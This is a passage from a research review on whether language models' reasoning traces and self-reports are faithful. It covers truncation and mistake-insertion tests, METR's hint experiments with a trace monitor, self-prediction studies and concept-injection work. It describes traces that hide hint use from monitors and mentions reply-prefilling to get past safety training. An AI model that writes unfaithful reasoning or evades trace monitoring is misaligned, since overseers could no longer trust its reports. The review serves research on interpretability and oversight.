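In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked the reasoning of a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each reasoning trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model answer from what was left each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence of four as it does after all four, the last three didn't determine the answer.

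The researchers also put mistakes into traces. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of the whole population that own at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It then got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, so the model had followed its altered trace.

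The table shows results for five of the eight sets. The scores in the first two columns are averages over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the traces. A score of 0 would mean that the answer never changed.

| Questions | Trace cut short | Mistake added | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
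| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended on its traces in algebra but very little in easy science, where it could answer the questions without them. In logic, the traces often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so they must have led the model away from correct answers nearly as often as towards them. A trace can therefore cause an answer even when its reasoning is bad.

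Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a trace might help the model other than through its stated reasoning. Writing a trace gives the network more computation before it answers, so they replaced the traces with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the extra computation alone does not explain why traces help. The model might also have encoded useful information in its choice of words, so they had another model reword the traces without seeing the questions. Accuracy stayed about the same.

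Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models of every size relied on traces less when the sums were easier. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern across languages. On knowledge questions, answers changed more after mistakes in the trace in languages with less training text, where models presumably know less without writing a trace.

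A low score on these tests doesn't prove that a trace is false. A model may determine immediately that ice melts in a warm room and then correctly explain why. But if the answer would have been the same whatever the trace contained, the trace doesn't need to be accurate for the model to answer correctly. The same is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1.

A high score also doesn't show that the answer follows from the trace for the reasons written there. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measure how much the model's predictions depend on anything else in the trace. Answers that depended more on these other parts tended to be less certain, but they weren't consistently less accurate. The doctor therefore can't assume from a correct diagnosis that the trace describes how the model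 reached it.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) compared more recent models' answers with and without a trace on 100 school maths problems. The trace changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures seem unreliable, because Claude's rate rose to 89% when Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, and sampling more traces should not change what a typical one does. GPT-5.2 and Claude also got only 78% of these easy problems right from a single trace, so the software may have misread some answers and counted them as changed.

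### When the model has to write out its steps

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that most hint tests use the wrong kind of hint. A model can use "the answer is C" without writing anything, so there is little need for it to mention the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B on maths problems that were too hard for them to solve without help, and provided 131 different hints to the answers. Some hints were simple, while others required several steps, such as counting the characters in a line of text, including spaces, and adding 4,002. When a model got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the hint.

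METR asked the models to solve each clue without writing out their reasoning, to measure how much they needed it. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without writing out steps. METR found only three of these runs in which the model may have neither shown those steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then wondered what 16 plus 7 is. METR counts this as faithful because the steps are all there, even though the dream is invented. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models often failed even on hard clues. The relaxed definition is enough for a reader who wants to know how the model got 23, but not for one who wants to know where the 7 and the 8 came from.

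METR also had another model, o3, read the traces and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the solver had, and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the runs without a clue. It did almost as well with simple clues that the traces often failed to mention. Detection may have been unusually easy, since a correct answer to a very hard problem stands out when the trace contains no solution. METR had to use an unnatural prompt, because without it Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually ignored the clues. METR notes that Anthropic had similar trouble when it tested Claude Opus 4, so plain hint tests may produce fewer and fewer cases where a model uses the hint.

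METR's reply therefore holds for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. Working out a dose for a patient with failing kidneys who takes four other drugs may be such a task, but making a diagnosis from a dozen attributes may not. The doctor can check by asking the model for diagnoses without a trace. If they nearly always match the ones it gives with a trace, the model doesn't need the trace, and METR's result gives her little reason to trust what is in it.

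*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people keep using traces to communicate with models and monitor them, but check a trace in some other way before accepting it as an explanation.

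## Checking whether a system knows itself better than an outsider could

A model's statement to the doctor that it relies on age may be right even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. The statement is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, by the criterion Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an accurate report that would fail this criterion. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, and he correctly says that he has a fever. His report depends on the state of his own body, but he knows nothing about his temperature that she doesn't. If a model's reports about itself are like this, we can't expect them to reveal anything that an outsider couldn't learn from the model's behaviour.

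To test whether a model can predict its own behavior better than an outsider can, researchers can show a second model many examples of that behavior, then have both models predict what the first will do in new cases. If the first model's predictions are more accurate, it presumably has information that the examples didn't contain.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked a model for the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Models also had to predict whether the next number they gave in a series would be even, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then submitted the original prompt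 in a separate conversation to see what the model did.

At first, the models' answers to questions about their own behaviour were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of questions about the first. They tested both on sets of prompts left out of the training.

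| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Greater ability can't explain the advantage, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. More examples would probably not have helped the outside model, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the weakest model, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

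Binder and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data included no questions about how the model would behave. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

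### Where the advantage disappears

The models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their own response. Training them to predict themselves did not consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if the user said "Are you sure?", and this failure matters more to the doctor. After training, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Making this prediction requires comparing what Llama would answer with and without the user's doubt. A claim that age affected a diagnosis requires the same kind of comparison, because it implies that the diagnosis might have been different at another age.

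Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test on questions of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Both models are small, however, and Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that did find an advantage when the change to the prompt was a hint.

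An outsider with good records can predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself can. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models could predict how often they would behave in certain ways on a set of evaluations. When the models could read their own past results, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same results, reached 0.28. A hospital with a long record of a model's behaviour may therefore learn more by giving the record to a different model than by asking the first model about itself.

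### Comparing a model with its near twin

Even when a model predicts its own behavior clearly better than an outsider does, there may be a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. If someone asks GPT-4o what Llama would write, GPT-4o may tend to give the word it would write itself. The same tendency makes Llama right about itself. A fairer outsider would be a model that already behaves almost exactly like the one being tested.

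Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Some were near twins that differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started. The researchers gave them pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the probabilities that the model gave the two sentences:

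direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. If a model uses its own sentence probabilities to answer, its replies should match those probabilities more closely than they match its twin's.

A model's replies matched another model's probabilities more closely the more similar the two models were, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. The same was true when the researchers asked models which word better continued a text, even for nonsense sentences with no right answer.

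Both measures usually favoured the grammatical sentence, so the models had not simply misunderstood the questions. But the correlation between the two measures was never above 0.25, even within one model. The models seem to answer questions about grammar using different information from the probabilities they use to write. The weak correlation also limits what the comparison can show, because replies that hardly match any model's probabilities have little room to match the model's own better than another's.

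These results don't contradict Binder and colleagues' main finding, because the models in the grammar study were not trained to predict themselves. Song and colleagues are right that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the two models were. The experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on Claude's answers partly addresses this objection, because the versions before and after that training were closely related, and the model's predictions matched the later version better. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were slightly more helpful than another model's. That finding is harder to defend, because the other explanations came from different model families, and a closely related model's explanations might have helped just as much.

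### A benchmark without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a self-advantage in models that had no training in self-prediction. They tested models such as GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash on four tasks:

- **Word prediction.** Name a particular word, such as the third, in the answer it would give to a question.
- **Ethical dilemmas.** Predict how it would divide its probability between two actions after reasoning at length.
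- **Finding the question.** Work out which of several similarly worded questions led to one of its answers.
- **Clues.** Write clues to a secret word so that a fresh copy of the model can guess it.

On average, the models did better than other models on these tasks when the behaviour was their own. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage.

Naphade and colleagues' benchmark provides weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' result because its outsiders had not been trained on thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour, as Binder's had. Naphade and colleagues also compared each model with an average of others, so a single good outsider might still have matched it, and they did not control for how alike the models were. The clue task hardly separates the models, since nearly all of them scored above 90%. The paper describes the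 word task as covering the first ten words in one place and the first three in another.

For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would decide after reasoning was closer to its eventual decision than its immediate answer was. This may reflect self-knowledge, but the request to predict may also just have made the model process the dilemma more carefully. When they looked inside a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that the request spread its attention over more of the text, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

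### When a model runs itself on the imagined case

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeed by self-simulation. Some layers of the network would compute "Fuji", as they would if the model were completing the sentence, and later layers would pick out the "u". This would explain the failures on longer tasks, because the network can't compute a whole film review before it writes the first word.

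If that is how it works, the model finds out what it would do much as anyone else could, by running the model. Researchers disagree about whether this is self-knowledge.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, proposes a "lightweight" definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example is temperature, a setting in the software that picks each token. The higher the temperature, the more often the software picks less probable tokens. They counted it as introspection when a model wrote a sentence about elephants and correctly inferred from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

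Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated this with four models from OpenAI and Google, but varied the request. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either. The task is hard because the network doesn't receive the temperature as an input. Still, a model that could consult its own probabilities would have had an advantage, because it could have detected words in the text to which it had assigned low probability.

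Song and colleagues therefore want a stricter definition, under which the model's method must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require the report to come from a second-order representation, an internal state that is about another internal state. They point out that a model uses its internal states when it judges whether a review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection.

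| Definition | What it requires | Does self-simulation count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* | An accurate report that the state helped cause | Probably, since the simulated answer produces the report |
| Binder and colleagues | A correct report that a stronger model could not give from the first model's training data | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | More reliability than any equally cheap outside method | Not if the outsider can run the model |
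| Singh and colleagues | Use of internal states beyond what the input provides, and a second-order representation | Not by itself |

Much of the disagreement is about what the outsider may do. In Binder and colleagues' study, the outsider could study the first model's past answers but could not run it on the new case. Song and colleagues cite that study as evidence of privileged access, although their own definition seems to exclude its result if the outsider can run the model. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that privileged access is hard to define precisely for programs that anyone can copy. Doing so requires limiting the outsider's computation or withholding something, such as the training data.

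A model that can simulate itself knows something about what it would do. This helps the doctor little, because she can submit the imagined case and see the answer, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. It would help her more if the model could report why it makes its decisions.

### Preferences that nobody described to the model

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested reports about reasons. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of decision. For example, Macbeth chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. Each character had five random numbers between −100 and 100, one for how much the character cared about each attribute. An option's score was the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by the character's number for it, and the character chose the option with the higher score.

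Suppose Macbeth's number is 60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos are equal on every other attribute. The first rates 1 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area, so it scores 60 × 1 − 40 × 0.5 = 40. The second rates 0.5 and 0 and scores 30, so Macbeth chooses the first.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the numbers. They then had the models make new choices as these characters and used those choices to work out how much each attribute counted. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

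| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences shown in the model's choices and the numbers behind its training examples | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The model's reports and the preferences shown in its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the model before fine-tuning and those same preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Common sense can't explain the result in the second row, because most people like high ceilings but Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ones. Models that had only common sense to go on could hardly guess the preferences at all (third row). The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred their preferences from their own choices, since no choices appeared in the conversations where they reported. However, the reports are far from exact, as a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the preferences. Plunkett and colleagues later raised the correlation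 by training the models to report.

The models may still not have observed anything about how they choose. Someone who had read 50 of Macbeth's decisions could conclude that he likes high ceilings and report this later from memory. Fine-tuning may have stored a similar fact in the models alongside the habit of choosing that way, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing the models with their versions before fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because those versions had never seen the decisions. An outsider trained on the same 5,000 examples would be a better comparison, and might report the preferences just as well.

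Researchers could also test whether the reports are causally grounded. They could change a model so that ceilings no longer affect its choices when it plays Macbeth, then check whether it still reports that ceilings matter.

### Models that describe their habits

The same doubt applies to broader habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic decisions or getting the user to say a certain word. The models could then describe the behaviour, although the examples never described it. One that had learned to write code with security flaws wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

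They attribute this to out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from many training examples without having them in its prompt or writing out the steps. The model would then have learned about itself much as an outsider could from the same examples. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest a simpler explanation for the insecure-code result. Text on the internet may already connect such code with statements about writing dangerous code, so training a model to produce the code could make it more likely to produce the statements.

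A later paper, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), shows that a single, very small addition to a model's weights can produce such self-descriptions. This addition adds one pattern to the model's activations, and the pattern's strength depends on the input. The researchers could then reproduce the full effect on behaviour by adding a fixed pattern while the model ran. The patterns were specific to each kind of behaviour, so the researchers had not found a general ability for self-examination.

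*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar result by Wang and colleagues, in which a model learned to take risks only through an added pattern and could still describe itself as risk-seeking. The paper takes this as a sign that such self-descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But a pattern that makes risky options more likely might also make the word "risk-seeking" more likely when someone asks the model to describe itself. Removing the pattern would then change both the choices and the description, even if the model never used information about its choices to describe itself.

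## Checking reports about internal states

When a model describes itself as risk-seeking, researchers can compare the claim with its choices, but they don't know which internal state, if any, the claim describes. They can avoid this problem by putting a known state into the model and asking whether it detects that state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this technique, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

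### How concept injection works

Suppose the concept is bread. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher has the model process "Tell me about bread" and records the activations in one layer just before the reply. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. If one of the numbers is 0.9 for bread and 0.2 on average, the difference is 0.7. The full list of differences is the pattern for bread.
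2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half the trials.
3. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, software adds the pattern, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations in the chosen layer. At a strength of 2, the number in the example rises by 1.4.
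4. He also runs trials in which he adds nothing.

Without the last step, a model that always claimed to detect a thought would get a perfect score. Anthropic's released models made no false claims in 100 of these trials.

In one trial, Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting. It said this at the start of its reply, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. It also called the thought "overly intense", which may be an embellishment, because the experiment can't test how a thought feels to a model.

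### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. For each criterion, the table gives an example of a report that would fail it.

| Criterion | Requirement | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report describes the state correctly | Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 |
| Grounding | If the state were different, the report would be too | A model calls itself a transformer because training taught it to |
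| Internality | The state affects the report inside the network, and not through text the model has already written | A model rereads its own sentences about bread and concludes that it is obsessed with bread |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before describing it | An injection makes "love" the likeliest next word, so the model completes "I am thinking about" with it |

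"Grounding" means the same as "causal grounding", and a "metacognitive representation" is a second-order representation. Concept injection tests the first three criteria fairly directly, because the researcher knows which concept was added, can leave it out, and can check whether the model claims to detect it before writing anything related to it.

Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for the fourth. The bread pattern makes a model more likely to write "bread" but has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so a model that answers "yes" must have done more than turn the pattern into a word. Lindsey takes this extra step as a sign that the model has registered something about its own state, if only that the state is unusual.

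### How often Claude succeeded

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the most effective strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It did better with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" than with other words. These models date from 2025, so the rate is weak evidence of what current models can do.

The success rate also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept as something in its own processing.

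An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But this may not hold for every model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injection shifted the model towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about the injection.

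### Getting a model to accept a word it didn't choose

Lindsey ran another experiment without mentioning injection to the model. He showed it a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, models usually called it an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the experiment and added the bread pattern to the activations for the text before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes claimed that it had intended to say it. Adding the pattern after the forced word, while the model processed the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The model was therefore using activations from before the word appeared when it judged whether it had chosen the word.

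This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the first one. People who want to get round a model's safety training sometimes write the start of its reply for it, so it can be useful for a model to check whether it produced the words in its reply. The check may be simple. Lindsey suggests that the network could compare the word with its earlier prediction. This comparison would use an internal state but need not represent it as an intention. The check also seems separate from the mechanism for detecting injected thoughts, because it was most sensitive to a different layer, just over halfway through the network.

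### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lindsey's 20% figure includes only trials in which the model both detected and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models at various layers and strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
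| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detection at the worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection and naming rates leave out incoherent replies, which are common when the injection is strong, so a model would detect a smaller share of all injections than the table suggests. There were also few trials without an injection. A model that raised a false alarm 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in 30 trials.

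Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the models' wrong guesses and the injected concepts. If the models could identify what had been injected, even their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Instead, the guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words. Qwen's tendency to guess "apple" is partly general, since it gives that word a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word". Llama has no such general tendency, and the researchers could not explain why it guessed "apple" too.

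They concluded that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. On this account, a model sometimes gets the name right because the injected pattern makes it more likely to write the word. Three further results fit this explanation:

- **Hints.** When the model's earlier "Ok" in the conversation was replaced by the injected word, Qwen's correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, and its detection by at most 11.4.
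- **Stopping early.** When the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began its reply, it detected the injection almost as often but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in the later layers.
- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as if the pattern needed time to overcome the default guess.

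Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may sense that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

Their controls also cast doubt on some of the detection claims. With an injection that often led Qwen to report an injected thought, it also claimed in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to affirm strange things doesn't explain all of its reports, though it probably explains some.

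In another control, the model had to judge whether a different model had received an injection, with no evidence either way. At many layers, it answered "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. At some early layers it answered "yes" less often, and Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that the prompt about the other model was much longer, and that an equally long prompt about the model itself lowered the rate in the same way.

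### How a "no" becomes a "yes"

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, looked for the mechanism behind detection in Gemma 3 27B. They found features in later layers, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No" when nobody has injected anything. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

To check this, they injected concepts but reset the 200 strongest gates to their values without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a concept and measured how often it could then name the injected one. Resetting the gates reduced this only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming depends largely on something other than these gates. This agrees with what Lederman and Mahowald inferred from the models' answers.

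The mechanism is more than a simple push towards "yes". In 23.3% of the pairs that Macar and colleagues built from easily detected concepts, an injection and its exact opposite both set it off. That couldn't happen if the mechanism only measured how far an injection pointed in one particular direction.

Training has a large effect on whether a model can detect a thought. Before its conversational training, Gemma reported a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B's developers have published versions of the model from each stage of training. It still couldn't tell the two cases apart after it was trained only to imitate good replies, but it could once it was trained on pairs of better and worse replies.

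Training can also hide the ability, because models learn to decline certain requests and many learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed an activation pattern involved in refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also describe a study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% after the prompt explained how introspection in such models might work. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the network has not registered a change.

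### Finding where the injection is

Researchers have to interpret a model's written reply, and they usually have another model do it. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a task that has one right answer. The prompt lists ten words, each with a label. The software adds a concept pattern to the activations for one word, or for none, and the model has to answer with that word's label or "none". Only the model's first token counts, so it can't get clues from its own reply.

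The table shows the accuracy of three small models when the labels were the digits 0 to 9. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Position found, digits in order | Position found, digits shuffled | Correct "none", in order | Correct "none", shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 44.5% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 35.7% | 70.0% | 13.3% |
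| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 62.4% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

When the digits were shuffled, Llama reported an injection in most trials that had none, so its reports in that version are unreliable. The test concepts also came from the 300 that the models had located best in earlier trials, so a typical concept would be harder to locate.

Zou and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. They identified 32 heads in the middle layers of each model that affect whether it reports an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer that affect which position it reports. They then set the middle-layer heads' outputs to those from an injection at one position and the later heads' outputs to those from an injection at another. The models named the later heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the middle-layer heads'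 position in 3% to 5%.

Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much for detection. That may be because the tasks differ. A model that has to report a position must carry information about it to the end of the prompt, which isn't necessary for a "yes" or "no" answer. In both studies, though, reporting that there is a disturbance depends on different parts of the network than describing it.

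### Labelling one's own activations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel think researchers have been too quick to call any of this introspection. They apply a definition that requires a system to use internal states beyond what the input provides and to have a second-order representation. They explain the second condition by comparison with computer programs. An ordinary program only uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

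Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can label its own activations. They showed Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels computed from the activations that the sentence had produced in the model. After seeing some examples, the model labeled new sentences better than chance.

In one version, the labels came from a classifier trained to separate wrong acts from acceptable ones using the model's activations. The model could therefore get most labels right by judging the acts, without consulting its activations. Singh and colleagues retrained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. The classifier's outputs still depended on the activations but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label.

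In another version, the labels came from the directions in which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial representation of each word, from before the network had processed the words together. These classifiers matched or beat the model at predicting the labels.

Singh and colleagues found the same thing in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. The model has to predict how strongly its activations favour each answer. Gemma 3 27B's predictions for the strength of the correct answer were right 48% of the time. A classifier given only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the contradiction, was right 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier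 used something as simple as how common the names are.

The test with shuffled labels is harsh. A person may know that he is sad and still be unable to report the value of an arbitrary formula applied to his nerve cells, so failing the test doesn't show that a model lacks access to meaningful states. The input-only classifiers are stronger evidence. They show that the experiments could not distinguish models that used their activations from models that ignored them, though they don't prove that the models tested ignored them.

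### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets their first condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But they object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone has changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together, so a model could be detecting either one.

Singh and colleagues added a condition they call "gaslight" to test whether the model can detect changes to its activations specifically. They inject nothing, but they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. A model with this ability should not report an injection.

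Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B first reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with very few false alarms. But when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they often reported an injection in the gaslight trials. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and it chose "injection" most often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also detected injections with two options but failed with three.

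Even a model that passed this test would not meet the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the activations, but the program would not represent anything about its own state.

### What defenders can reply

Zou and colleagues reject the idea that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. They argue that a model has introspective access to a change inside its network if that change causes an accurate report by a route inside the network. Much of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means. An internal route may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model can detect tampering. Singh and colleagues ask for more because a term such as "introspective awareness" suggests more than an internal route.

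Defenders can also point out that the gaslight prompt does alter the model's internal state. A model that can report only an injection or nothing cannot describe that change correctly. This reply doesn't explain the failures when models had three options, but those failures were found in particular open models. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which are not available outside Anthropic. Lindsey found that when he injected a concept over a sentence, Claude could still copy out the sentence correctly and, when asked instead what word it was thinking about, could name the concept. So Claude was not simply treating the concept as part of the text. But he did not ask it to classify the concept as text or injection, the distinction that Singh and colleagues' models failed to make.

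Zou and colleagues ran two controls that address simpler versions of the objection. In the first, they replaced one of the ten listed words with the concept's own word, without an injection. The models rarely picked out its position, so an odd word in the prompt is not enough to produce correct answers. In the second, they injected random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns. The models found the position in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials, and reported an injection no more often than when there was none. These results rule out a program that measures only the size of the injected pattern.

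The second control is weaker than it looks because the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best, but had not selected among the random patterns. A detector that responded to certain kinds of unusual activation would pass both controls. Neither control repeats the gaslight test, in which the prompt tells the model to be preoccupied with something.

Zou and colleagues' strongest evidence for a second-order representation is that the models could have information about the position without reporting it. When the researchers reset the middle-layer heads, the models mostly answered "none", even though the later heads still supplied the position, so the models were not turning the injection directly into an answer. But a fire alarm can have one circuit that sets off the bell and another that shows which room is on fire, without representing itself. The later studies have found a mechanism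 with separate stages, which is part of what Singh and colleagues asked for. Those studies have not shown that any stage represents the model's own state as such.

### States that a model can put into words

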